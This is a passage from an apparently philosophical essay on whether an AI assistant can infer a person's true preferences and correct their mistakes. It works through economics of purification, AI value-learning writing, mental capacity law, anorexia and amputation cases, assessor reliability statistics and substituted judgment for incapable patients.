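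One defense of purification, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality (how someone reasons) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together). It argues that structural rationality can explain the idea behind purification without assuming an inner agent. This answers the complaint about psychology, but Dana could make her attitudes fit together by giving up either the plan or the order.

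Hausman treats preferences as evidence about well-being, not as what well-being consists of. In *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticize. His version doesn't need a latent preference in every case, because some other fact might show which dinner is better for Dana. But an assistant using his version would need a theory of well-being.

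Bernheim can reply that his method was never meant to find latent preferences. Infante and colleagues consider the approach he developed with Rangel similar to purification because it can discard some choices. But the approach doesn't assume that the person has consistent underlying preferences, and in Dana's case it avoids the objection by giving no answer.

### Judging opportunities instead

Under Sugden's opportunity criterion, which he proposed in 2004, an arrangement is better if it gives people more opportunity to get whatever they may turn out to want. He would use this criterion instead of asking which choices express the real preference. A menu that contains everything on another menu and something more offers more opportunity, even to someone whose tastes change by the hour.

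Economists usually address their advice to an imaginary planner who wants to make people better off. Infante and colleagues suggest thinking of citizens as principals and officials as their agents instead. Citizens may know that their choices depend on how options are presented and still want their agents to respect those choices. An AI assistant's principal might well want the same from the assistant.

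Under this criterion, Dana's assistant would fill the fridge and leave the takeaway app alone if vegetables were free. But suppose she has £20 to spend on dinner and the vegetables cost £8. If the assistant buys them, she can cook or order a takeaway costing up to £12. If it doesn't, she can order one costing up to £20 but can't cook. Neither menu contains all the other's options, so comparing them this way doesn't settle which is better.

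Bernheim's test for misunderstanding suggests another difficulty, which is that an extra option may not benefit someone who misunderstands it. Norma, who misremembers a box of pears as a box of bananas, may do worse with that box on the menu than without it. An assistant that cares about opportunity therefore still has reason to correct false beliefs.

### Learning values or defining them

Armstrong makes a similar point about AI in *Learning values, or defining them?*. He compares the question of whether a teapot is orbiting between Earth and Mars with the question of who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which the referee allowed a goal that Diego Maradona had scored with his hand. Nobody has searched enough of space to be sure about the teapot, but the question seems to have a definite answer. We already know everything relevant about the match, but who won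 depends on whether winning means having the official result or playing by the rules.

Researchers often say they use a procedure, P, to estimate a person's true reward function, R. Armstrong thinks most of them are instead defining the person's values as whatever P produces. To claim that P estimates R, they would have to show that R exists in the way the teapot might.

Researchers who believe in R will respond to a strange result by trying to make P more accurate, while those who regard P as a definition will ask whether it is a good one. Armstrong thinks asking whether the definition is good is more useful even if a true R exists, because nobody has defined R satisfactorily, and it is hard to make a procedure approach something undefined.

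*Learning known information when the information is not* suggests a position between these two, in which a person has clear preferences within many partial models of the world and some process of synthesis constructs the "true" reward from them. Dana's taste for noodles and her pride in cooking could then both be facts about her, although her overall ranking of the two dinners was not.

Christiano suspects cognitive science will show that the question of what a person wants "wasn't well defined". If so, an assistant will need something else to guide it. A reader suggested that the assistant could try to increase the person's agency whenever their preference is unclear, even if that means satisfying the preference less well. This is close to Sugden's proposal.

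### The reasons behind a preference

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that preferences are a poor representation of what people value, even when they are consistent. A preference only ranks one option above another, without giving a reason. In the paper's proposed model, people first evaluate options by concepts such as health or beauty, then weigh those evaluations against each other where they can, and finally decide.

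Dana's reasons matter when a new option appears. If she plans to cook because she wants to eat healthily, a restaurant that delivers good salads might suit her at both times of day, but it won't if she wants the satisfaction of making a meal. An assistant that knew her reasons could find such an option without deciding which of her existing choices was a mistake. But it would have to learn those reasons, and according to the paper, her decisions alone may reveal too little.

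Sometimes weighing two options doesn't settle how they compare. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democracy while facing a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone might reasonably prefer neither option without considering them equally good. A single reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

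The paper expresses less concern about everyday decisions. It lists buying groceries among the narrow tasks where people can usually trade one value against another, such as quality against cost, and where a single score may be good enough. Most of Dana's shopping probably fits this description, though her dinner may not.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant instead of with its principal's preferences. When options are hard to compare, a good assistant helps the person make an informed choice without judging which is best. They acknowledge that this standard is normative, and they want society to decide its content.

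### If there is nothing to discover

If Dana has no latent preference between the two dinners, an error model that counts the evening order as a mistake assigns her one, and even a complete understanding of her brain could not show that it was the wrong one. This strengthens premise 4, because the best reply to it was that the missing assumptions are facts about her psychology. That reply still works for slips, false beliefs and energy tariffs, and perhaps for the many comparisons on which people are as steady as the students were about the keyboard and the trackball.

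The same supposition weakens premise 2, which says that an assistant needs an error model to help someone by departing from their choices. If Dana has no hidden want, overriding her order can't satisfy one. The assistant could still help her by a different standard, such as whether she has more opportunities.

Dana's assistant could also openly do what Infante and colleagues call regularisation. An economist mapping unemployment may have to assign a worker with two homes to one address, without claiming to have discovered where the worker really lives. Infante and colleagues think a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient might similarly adjust the patient's inconsistent survey answers to fit a workable model. The assistant could buy vegetables for three dinners a week because it has to buy something, without telling Dana that this is what she truly wants.

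Each of these alternatives requires a value judgment, so the hidden step remains. But valuing Dana's opportunities doesn't require a view about whether she ought to cook, which counts against premise 5.

But an assistant that stopped looking for an error model still wouldn't be neutral. In the experiments by Ariely and colleagues, asking people whether they would accept a certain price changed the price they then named. If Dana constructs her preference when her assistant asks about dinner, the wording and timing of the question may help determine what she wants.

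## When the law lets others overrule a person's decision

When a patient refuses an operation that would save her life, doctors or judges have to decide whether her refusal stands, sometimes within days, and they can't wait for a theory of latent preferences. In many countries the answer depends on whether she has capacity, the legal status of being able to make a particular decision for oneself. If she has it, her refusal is final, however foolish other people think it is, and if not, somebody else decides for her.

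Capacity law is a long-tested attempt to overrule some decisions without judging whether they are good. If it works, it might give Dana's assistant an error model that requires no view about what is worth wanting.

### Status, outcome and function

Under a status test, people lack capacity because they belong to a certain group, such as children or people with schizophrenia. Under an outcome test, they lack it if they made a decision that no sensible person would make. Under a functional test, they lack it only if they can't carry out the steps of making a decision, such as understanding the facts and reasoning from them. Like a soft paternalist, an assessor who uses a functional test looks at how someone reached a choice, not at whether it was wise.

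Status tests are quick, but they take decisions away from people who can make them. Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005) write in *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients* that, until recently, people commonly presumed that serious mental illness made a patient incapable of consenting to treatment. *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients*, a review of 37 papers, found that most psychiatric in-patients have capacity; the median share who lacked it was 29 per cent.

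An outcome test would make the right to refuse almost worthless, because nobody tries to overrule a patient who agrees with the doctors. In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V*, the English judge MacDonald (2015) warns that judging the merits of a refusal risks penalizing people for their individuality. He quotes Peter Jackson, another judge, who said this reasoning would allow "the tail of welfare to wag the dog of capacity." Jackson was ruling on the case of a woman with a gangrenous foot. According to the judgment, which BioDiritto reproduces, some of her doctors thought she lacked capacity, and others thought she was simply making an unwise decision.

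Most modern reformers therefore favour a functional test. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) wants assessors to consider a person's ability to make a decision, not the outcome of that decision, and to take account of any support available to the person.

### The Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets a mainly functional test of capacity. Adults are presumed to have capacity until someone establishes otherwise. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision," or before taking all practicable steps to help them decide.

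A person is unable to make a decision if she can't do one of these things:

- understand the relevant information, including the foreseeable consequences of each choice
- retain that information
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision

An impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain must also cause the inability, and whoever claims that a person lacks capacity must show that this is more likely than not. Capacity applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so the same person may be able to decide what to have for dinner but not whether to sell her house.

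The Act keeps part of the old status test by requiring an impairment. If two people are equally bad at weighing information, it allows others to overrule only the one whose mind or brain is impaired. Critics charge that capacity law may be inherently discriminatory. *Towards the Next Generation of Law* (2022), an article on reforming the Act, notes that this criticism has developed entirely since the 1990s. Critics now often base it on the UN's disability convention.

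Many doctors in the United States use a similar list of abilities from the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) explains how to assess each one.

| Ability | What the patient has to do | What the doctor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasp the basic meaning of what the doctor has explained | What is the treatment, and what are its risks? |
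| Appreciation | Accept that the illness and its likely consequences apply to her | What will happen to you without treatment? |
| Reasoning | Compare the options by a rational process | Why is this option better than the other? |
| Expressing a choice | State clearly what she wants | Have you decided, and what have you decided? |

These tests make one of the hard cases about mistakes much easier, because nobody has to decide whether God forbids blood transfusions. An adult believer who refuses one has capacity if she knows that she may die and takes that into account. A court may still disregard her refusal if it isn't her own decision. University Hospital Southampton describes a case in which a mother pressed her daughter to refuse a transfusion. The court held that a refusal is not effective if misinformation has diminished the patient's capacity or someone has overborne her will.

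### Patients with gangrene

In 1993 doctors found gangrene in the foot of a 68-year-old patient at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. He had schizophrenia and delusions about a grand international career in medicine. The surgeon gave him at most a 15 per cent chance of surviving without an amputation. The patient said he would rather die with both feet than live with one.

Mr Justice Thorpe ruled on the case, known as *Re C*, that October. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1993), he held that a patient who understands the nature, purpose and effects of a treatment can refuse it, even if chronic mental illness impairs his general capacity. Thorpe found that the patient had understood and retained what the doctors told him, believed it "in his own way", and made a clear choice. He barred the hospital from amputating, then or later, without the patient's written consent.

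That last finding required some judgment, because there is no exact point at which a person with an odd version of the medical facts stops believing them. By contrast, Mills & Reeve's *Court of Protection authorises lifesaving amputation in a best interests case* (2026) describes LE, a 46-year-old woman with schizophrenia and diabetes who had severe gangrene in her fingers and toes. She asked the doctors to delay surgery because she thought the dead tissue was "dirt" that would wash off. She lacked capacity, and the court authorized the operation. Her error resembles that of the man who mistakes petrol for gin, and we can recognize it without judging whether life after an amputation is worth living.

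The case of Mr B, another patient described by University Hospital Southampton, is less clear. In 2015 a judge found that he had only a limited understanding of information about his foot and couldn't weigh the evidence. But Mr B had opposed amputation for a year, and his refusal fitted his long-standing religious beliefs and fierce independence. Someone who knew only that he refused could not have told how much of his refusal came from poor understanding and how much from those beliefs.

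### The woman who refused dialysis

The patient in the King's College Hospital case was a woman whose kidneys had failed after a suicide attempt. Dialysis would probably have saved her life. One of her consultants put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85 to 95 per cent. But if they hadn't recovered within three months, he put the chance of later recovery below 20 per cent, and about nine weeks had already passed.

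She refused further treatment because it was painful and exhausting, and she feared needing dialysis for life. She also didn't want to be poor, grow old or lose her looks, and she thought she would never regain what she called her "sparkle". Many people found these reasons shallow.

Two psychiatrists concluded that she couldn't use or weigh the information about her prognosis. In their view, she rejected good news out of hand and couldn't imagine a future in which she had recovered. A third thought she had capacity, but MacDonald found significant shortcomings in his report. Hospital doctors had also reached different conclusions in the weeks before.

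MacDonald ruled that she had capacity. The medical notes showed that doctors had often given her guarded forecasts, so her fear of lifelong dialysis wasn't irrational. Several times she had acknowledged that she might recover but said she still didn't want to live. He also relied on a general rule that a person who can use and weigh a piece of information decides how much weight it deserves, and may give it none.

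This rule does much to keep other people's values out of the test. But a patient who can't weigh her prognosis and one who gives it no weight may both reply "I don't care whether I get better." The refusal before the court could be explained by either a defect in the patient's reasoning or an unusual set of values, so the court faced the same problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe with a policy.

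MacDonald used her life history to choose between these explanations. Her daughters testified that she had always lived for her looks, men and money, and that her refusal fit this. 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015) defends MacDonald's detailed description of her life as a proper attempt to examine her whole personality. He called the case finely balanced and accepted that several interpretations of the evidence were reasonable. Even if he had found her unable to weigh the information, he would have struggled to decide whether the cause was a personality disorder or plain stubbornness.

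His summary of the legal principles no longer has the standing it once had. Mental Capacity Law and Policy, a website about this area of law, now calls it "then-authoritative".

### When an illness changes what someone values

Her daughters could say that she had always been like this, whereas the families of people with anorexia nervosa often say that the person used to be different. Someone with anorexia may understand that she could starve to death and still refuse food, because being thin has come to matter more to her than staying alive.

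Tan, Hope and colleagues examined this possibility in *Competence to Make Treatment Decisions in Anorexia Nervosa*. They interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. The patients also took the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), a structured interview of about 20 minutes that scores the four abilities. According to *But I Don't Feel It*, a commentary on the study, the researchers had noticed in their clinical work that this tool might not suit people with anorexia. They found that the patients' understanding was generally intact but that the disorder had altered their values, and that some had difficulty processing their thoughts. Ten patients are too few to show how common this is, but the study does show that someone can pass a test of understanding while her illness shapes what she wants.

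Some clinicians reply that such patients don't really pass. *First, do no harm* argues that people with anorexia are often good at listing the risks of refusing treatment but don't appreciate that those risks apply to them. This may be true of a patient who agrees that starvation kills people but thinks she is in no danger herself. Her belief is false, and a doctor can test it against her blood results. But suppose a patient accepts that she will probably die and refuses anyway. A doctor who says she doesn't appreciate her death has to assume that anyone who did would eat, so "appreciation" then includes a judgment about what matters.

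The phrase "use or weigh" allows a similar step. *Problems of Control* describes how English courts have found incapacity in anorexia by pointing to a loss of control. In one case the judge held that an "obsessive fear of weight gain" overpowered all the patient's other thoughts. Research by Tan and colleagues is evidence for this approach, because patients reported that they had trouble eating and accepting treatment even when they wanted to. A court can rely on these patients' own wish to recover, but some patients have no such wish, and MacDonald's rule allows a patient to give her survival no weight.

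Another proposal is to disregard "pathological values", meaning values that come from the illness. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the objection that such assessments are circular, since they presume that a patient lacks capacity because she has anorexia. One could try to avoid this circularity by looking at when the value appeared and whether it fades with treatment. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, note that patients can later change their minds about compulsion. Their later approval is a good reason to treat some patients, but relying on it still requires giving the recovered self authority over the ill one. People's values also change for reasons that nobody calls an illness, such as having a child.

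*The ability to value* would add a requirement that patients be able to value things at all, but it rejects any test of which values are correct. It notes that many people with anorexia prize thinness but also don't want to die. An advantage of this approach is that it starts from a conflict the patient recognizes. But most people have conflicting values when they face a hard decision, so an assessor needs some way to tell ordinary conflict from an impaired ability to value.

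Doctors disagree about how far anorexia undermines capacity. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* rejects the generalization that patients with anorexia lack it, and cites a study of 70 women by Elzakkers and colleagues in which clinicians judged 46 to have full capacity. The MacCAT-T, a structured interview for assessing capacity, put the number at 43. *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (Open Justice Court of Protection, 2024) describes a member of the public who watched one English hearing and found the patient so eloquent that she wondered whether any patient with anorexia could ever be found to have capacity.

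### Whether riskier choices need more capacity

Appelbaum describes a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous ulcer on her foot. She refuses an amputation, saying she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. She has seemed confused over the past year and may be depressed. He thinks she is competent if she has the four abilities, but he also thinks doctors should require a relatively high level of them because her life is at stake.

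Under the sliding scale, riskier choices require more decision-making capacity. Its best-known defence comes from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whose 1989 book is cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*. Appelbaum writes that a US presidential commission endorsed the sliding scale and that many experts think courts already apply it.

The case for the scale rests on the two errors an assessor can make, which Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Capacity Assessment Be Risk-Sensitive?*, describe as failing to protect an incapable patient and violating the autonomy of a capable one. Let p be the probability that the patient is capable, A the harm of overruling her if she is, and H the harm of obeying her if she isn't. Letting her decide has the lower expected harm when (1 − p)H is less than pA, which means

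p > H / (A + H).

If the two harms are equal, the assessor should let her decide when p is above 50 per cent. If H is nine times as large as A, p has to be above 90 per cent.

Critics such as the philosopher Mark Wicclair object that danger doesn't make a decision harder to understand. On the sliding scale, the woman could be competent to accept the amputation but not to refuse it, even though her abilities are the same. Defenders accept this because accepting and refusing carry different risks. A critic can answer that higher stakes justify a more careful assessment but not a higher threshold for competence, much as a doctor might repeat a blood test before major surgery without changing what counts as a normal result. The English Act is closer to the critics' view, since it sets the same standard of proof for every decision.

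The formula also contains two value judgments, A and H. H is small for a patient who thinks losing a foot is worse than death. An assessor who uses the ordinary view of death makes H large, and so demands more of her because she disagrees with that view. The scale may still be the right policy, but it brings back part of the outcome test.

### How often assessors agree

If the test depended mainly on each assessor's values, one would expect assessors to disagree often. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

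κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Clinicians relying on their own judgment have judged patients' capacity to consent inconsistently. In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimers-disease* (Marson, 1997), five experienced physicians watched the same videotaped interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. They agreed about the healthy people but not about the patients. Appelbaum gives the kappa as 0.14 and reports that it rose to 0.46 when physicians had specific legal standards to apply.

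Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, also found that five specialists differed greatly in their assessments of 34 outpatients with schizophrenia. But each specialist interviewed the patients separately about a medical scenario from a different field, so some of the differences may have come from the scenarios.

Cairns and colleagues tested a more structured method on 55 psychiatric in-patients in London. Two researchers interviewed each patient separately, one to seven days apart, using the MacCAT-T and an ordinary clinical interview. They agreed on 91 per cent of the patients. One researcher judged that 24 patients lacked capacity and the other judged that 25 did, so chance alone would have produced about 51 per cent agreement. Kappa was therefore (0.91 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.82. Four senior clinicians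 then read the transcripts. Raymont, Buchanan and colleagues did a similar study with general medical patients in *The inter-rater reliability of mental capacity assessments*.

| Study | Who assessed whom, and how | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Marson | Five physicians watching videotapes of 45 older people | 0.14 |
| Cairns and colleagues | Two researchers in separate structured interviews | 0.82 |
| Cairns and colleagues | Researcher and senior clinicians, transcripts only | 0.60 |
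| Cairns and colleagues | Researcher and senior clinicians, transcripts with a clinical summary | 0.84 |
| Cairns and colleagues | Researchers and the patients' own clinical team | 0.51 |
| Raymont and colleagues | Expert panel reading transcripts from 40 medical in-patients | 0.76 |

These results are impressive, though only 43 per cent of the patients whom Cairns and colleagues approached completed both interviews, and ward staff had excluded some of the most disturbed patients. Agreement on the scores can be even higher. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, three psychiatrists scored 39 in-patients, and their agreement on the four abilities was between 0.96 and 1, where 1 is perfect. But a score doesn't determine whether a patient has capacity, because the MacCAT-T has no pass mark and the assessor has to choose one.

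When Cairns and colleagues discussed the cases they had disagreed on, they found that most of the disputes were about reasoning and appreciation. Some assessors thought a few sensible answers or a glimpse of insight was enough, while others treated any significant inconsistency as a failure. The researchers also thought assessors were probably biased towards finding capacity in patients who made the "correct" decision and accepted treatment, which would mean they were unintentionally applying the outcome test.

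Structured instruments also don't all identify the same people as lacking capacity. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) studied 195 patients on a medical ward. A senior psychiatrist judged that 14 lacked capacity, not counting 38 who were unconscious or severely impaired. A standard questionnaire had a sensitivity of 35.7 per cent, or 5 of those 14, compared with 57.1 per cent for experienced ward clinicians. The psychiatrist may have been wrong about some of the 14, but as Appelbaum notes, there is no clear standard to check such judgments against. Two assessors can agree because both have seen a real disability or because both think that no sane person would choose to die.

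The four abilities are still the usual basis for new assessment tools. *Assessment of decisional capacity*, a review of tools that might help with requests for assisted suicide, found 23, six of them published since 2018, and most rely on these abilities. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* criticizes the MacCAT-T for measuring all four mainly through intellectual performance and giving little attention to emotion.

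### Applying the test to Dana

Capacity law is good evidence that people can agree on procedures for overruling some choices without agreeing on how to live. An assistant could adopt several of its rules. It could presume that Dana knows what she is doing, show her how rarely she cooks before concluding that she can't plan, and refuse to treat a choice as a mistake merely because it is unwise. This counts against premise 5. Value judgments remain about which beliefs are too distorted, which values belong to an illness and how much risk is too much, but these are far narrower than a theory of the human good.

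But Dana would pass the test at breakfast and again at seven in the evening. Each time, she understands both dinners, remembers what she knows about them, weighs them and states a choice. Appelbaum mentions that frequent reversals may indicate a lack of capacity when a psychiatric or neurological condition causes them, but nothing suggests that Dana has one. So the law wouldn't let others override either decision. It determines only whether others may override a person, not which of two competent but conflicting decisions a helper should serve.

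Courts also apply the test to few decisions, and with great care. To decide whether a woman could refuse a treatment, MacDonald heard from three psychiatrists and a daughter and read weeks of medical notes, and a lawyer represented the woman. Dana's assistant decides about the shopping every day, and nobody reviews its decisions.

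## Deciding what an incapable person would have chosen

When a patient lacks capacity, somebody else has to choose her treatment. In many places that person must follow a rule called substituted judgment and decide as the patient would have if she could. This surrogate is in much the same position as an intent-aligned assistant, since both are trying to do what another person wants without being able to ask. Courts and doctors have worked with the rule for about fifty years, and to apply it they have to consider what to do about mistakes the patient would have made.

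### Wishes, instructions and interests

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the usual order of priority. Doctors first look for an advance directive, an instruction the patient left while she still had capacity. If there is none, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, working from the patient's past decisions and values. If nobody knows enough about her for that, the surrogate decides by her best interests, which traditionally means what a reasonable person would want in her place, such as freedom from pain.

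Suppose Martin, a retired carpenter, is unconscious after a stroke and can't breathe without a ventilator. If he once signed a form refusing ventilators, the doctors follow the form. If he signed nothing but often told his sister that he would hate to depend on a machine, she can work out that he would refuse. If he has no family or friends, the doctors do what would be good for most patients in his condition.

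The distinction between the patient's wishes and his interests is less sharp in practice. The English Mental Capacity Act uses the term "best interests", but requires the person deciding to consider the patient's past and present wishes, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced his decision.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of substituted judgment, the counterfactual question of what the patient would have decided and the normative claim that others ought to do it. Even if others knew exactly what the patient would have decided, they would still need to justify doing it.

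### Quinlan, Saikewicz and Cruzan

In 1975 Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, fell into a coma from which doctors didn't expect her to recover. Her father asked for authority to have her respirator turned off. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that she had a right to refuse it, and that her guardian and family could use their best judgment about whether she would have done so. The judges imagined her miraculously and briefly lucid and aware of her condition, and had no doubt that she could then choose to stop treatment. Their thought experiment already corrects her ignorance, since she never actually knew her prognosis.

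The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court extended the idea in 1977. Joseph Saikewicz was 67 and had leukaemia and a mental age of under three. Chemotherapy offered him a 30 to 50 per cent chance of remission that would probably last 2 to 13 months. Most people who can choose accept those odds. But he would have suffered the side effects without understanding why anyone was hurting him, and the court approved withholding the treatment. It said it sought the decision he would make if he were competent, taking into account that he was not and never would be.

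It is hard to see what could make an answer to that question true. Saikewicz had never made a competent decision, and a version of him who could would have been a very different man. The encyclopedia's article says that substituted judgment doesn't seem to apply to people like him. The court was persuaded by how chemotherapy would feel to him, which is a judgment about his interests, though one closely tailored to him as an individual. The article recommends this tailoring for people who can't make a decision but do care about some things, such as a child who can't weigh up two operations but loves dancing.

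In *Cruzan* (1990), the US Supreme Court considered how much evidence of a patient's wishes a state may demand before doctors withdraw life support. Nancy Cruzan had been in a vegetative state since a car crash in 1983, and her parents wanted her feeding tube removed. She had once told a housemate that she wouldn't want to live as a "vegetable". Missouri required clear and convincing evidence of her wishes, and its courts decided that the remark wasn't enough. The Supreme Court upheld Missouri's rule by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a mistaken decision to continue treatment can be corrected later, but a mistaken decision to stop it can't. Justice Brennan, dissenting, argued that keeping someone alive against her wishes also does her irreversible harm.

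Missouri's rule resembles the sliding scale for capacity, since it weighs one kind of error more heavily than the other. It protects life when the evidence about a patient is thin, whatever she would have wanted. (More witnesses later came forward, a Missouri judge allowed the removal, and Cruzan died that December.)

### Copying a mistake or correcting it

Suppose Martin also has pneumonia, and his sister knows he would have refused antibiotics because he believed they damage the heart. If she applies substituted judgment literally, she must refuse them. In 2007, the philosophers Broström, Johansson and Nielsen called it a fundamental problem that the standard doesn't specify how competent the decision-maker should imagine the patient to be, or in what circumstances.

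One sensible answer is to imagine the conversation Martin would have had with a doctor. If an explanation would have changed his mind, his sister should accept the antibiotics. If he would have listened and still refused, she should refuse, because the doctors would have had to respect that refusal if he were awake and capable of deciding. This approach agrees with Bernheim's test, under which a choice is a mistake if it depends on a misunderstanding.

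The conversation would not correct every failing. Martin may have put off every unpleasant appointment of his life, in which case he would probably have agreed to an operation but delayed it until it was too late. Hardly anyone thinks his sister should delay it for him. A choice Martin makes himself has authority because he made it, but a choice his sister only predicts can't have authority for that reason. If it deserves respect, this is presumably because it expresses what he cared about, and his habit of delay doesn't express that.

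Phillips and Wendler defend this kind of substituted judgment in *Clarifying and defending the endorsed life approach to surrogate decision-making*. Roughly, the surrogate chooses the treatment that best fits the kind of life the patient valued, even if the patient would have chosen something else. The danger is that relatives may keep correcting for Martin's fear, stubbornness and bad habits until they are following the wishes of a very sensible person who may not be much like him.

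A different approach comes from Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), which recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty said that if nobody can determine a person's will and preferences after significant efforts, others must act on what it called the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests. Some governments, including Australia's, read the treaty as still allowing substitute decisions as a last resort.

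Under the committee's standard, supporters should look for what the person is expressing, including through gestures and behaviour, and should avoid replacing an odd wish with a sensible one. The standard is less clear about what to do when a person's will and preferences conflict, and the treaty names both without ranking them. The psychiatrist George Szmukler reads "will" as a person's lasting commitments and "preferences" as present inclinations, and gives priority to the will when they differ. On his reading, Dana's plan to cook might be her will and the noodles only a preference.

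| Standard | False belief a doctor could have corrected | Habit that works against the patient's own aims | Unusual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal substituted judgment | Copy | Copy | Follow |
| Substituted judgment after an imagined explanation | Correct | Copy | Follow |
| Endorsed life | Correct | Correct | Follow |
| Best interpretation of will and preferences | Probably correct | Depends on how one ranks will and preferences | Follow |
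| Best interests, judged by a reasonable person | Correct | Correct | Disregard |

### Margo

Sometimes a patient's earlier wishes conflict with how she seems to feel now. *Advance Directives*, which proposes authenticity as the single principle for such decisions, opens with the best-known case. As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She read mysteries without keeping her place, painted the same picture again and again, and seemed to him one of the happiest people he had known.

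In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin supposed that years earlier Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now had pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. He thought her doctors should respect the document and let her die.

Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in how life feels, such as enjoying a sandwich. Critical interests are interests in the things one cares about going well, whether or not one notices. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, so it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even after he dies. Similarly, Dworkin held that Margo's wish for her life not to end in dementia is still hers although she has forgotten it. In his view, she can't replace that wish with a new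 one because she has lost the capacity for autonomy.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser had already argued in 1986 that decisions can affect only the present and future, so interests a patient no longer has shouldn't control them. She also suggested that dementia may change someone so much that the patient is now a different person. In her 1995 reply to Dworkin, she objected on more practical grounds that competent people often revise their plans when life turns out differently than they expected, and that strict obedience to the document would deny Margo that freedom. She added that people sign such documents without the information a doctor must give before an operation, and may badly misjudge what dementia will be like for them.

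That last point means the document itself may be a mistake. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be frightened and miserable, she was wrong, since she is content, and there is a good case for treating the pneumonia. But if she expected to be happy and found the idea of such happiness degrading, she made no factual error. Dworkin's case is then much stronger, and the remaining dispute is whether a value she used to hold can outweigh the pleasure she feels now.

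Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, takes a position between them. She thinks a patient's present interests keep their authority as long as the patient can still value things, even if the patient can't work out how to act on those values. Someone with moderate Alzheimer's who has stopped caring about independence but still cares about her family has a strong claim to go on living. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* goes further, arguing that respect for autonomy requires others to honour only desires that the patient can still be said to have.

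Dworkin ranks Margo's earlier wishes above her later ones because she was autonomous only when she formed the earlier ones. That reason doesn't apply to Dana, who is autonomous both at breakfast and at seven.

### How often surrogates are right

Substituted judgment also needs accurate predictions, and surrogates often get them wrong. In the standard test, a patient says which treatments she would want in hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma after a stroke, and a surrogate separately tries to predict her answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, and those the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin.

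Even this may overstate what surrogates know about the individual. In a study of stroke decisions, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug, and 195 said yes. Surrogates predicted 96 per cent of the answers correctly, but predicting "yes" for every patient would have been correct for 97.5 per cent. The surrogates also answered "yes" 195 times, so chance alone would have produced agreement of 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95.1 per cent. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore only (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18.

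Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, tested whether reading or discussing a patient's advance directive helps a surrogate predict the patient's wishes. The study included 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen. Some surrogates read a directive that the patient had completed, some read it and discussed it with the patient, and a control group did neither. All the surrogates then predicted the patient's wishes about four treatments in nine scenarios. Neither reading nor discussion significantly improved accuracy for any treatment or scenario. Among pairs in which the patient had no earlier directive, discussion did make patients feel that their surrogates understood them better.

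More recent trials are somewhat more encouraging. *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* (Martins, Sousa and colleagues, 2022) studied 58 pairs of patients and surrogates in Portuguese palliative care. After a doctor led a discussion of the patient's directive, agreement rose on 8 of 12 questions, compared with 3 of 12 in the control group, but the differences were not statistically significant. *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, a Swiss trial of 115 patients, found that surrogates or doctors knew the patient's wishes in 62 per cent of cases after a planning consultation and 30 per cent without one. The consultation made little difference to whether those wishes were fulfilled, except that more patients spent their last days where they had wanted to.

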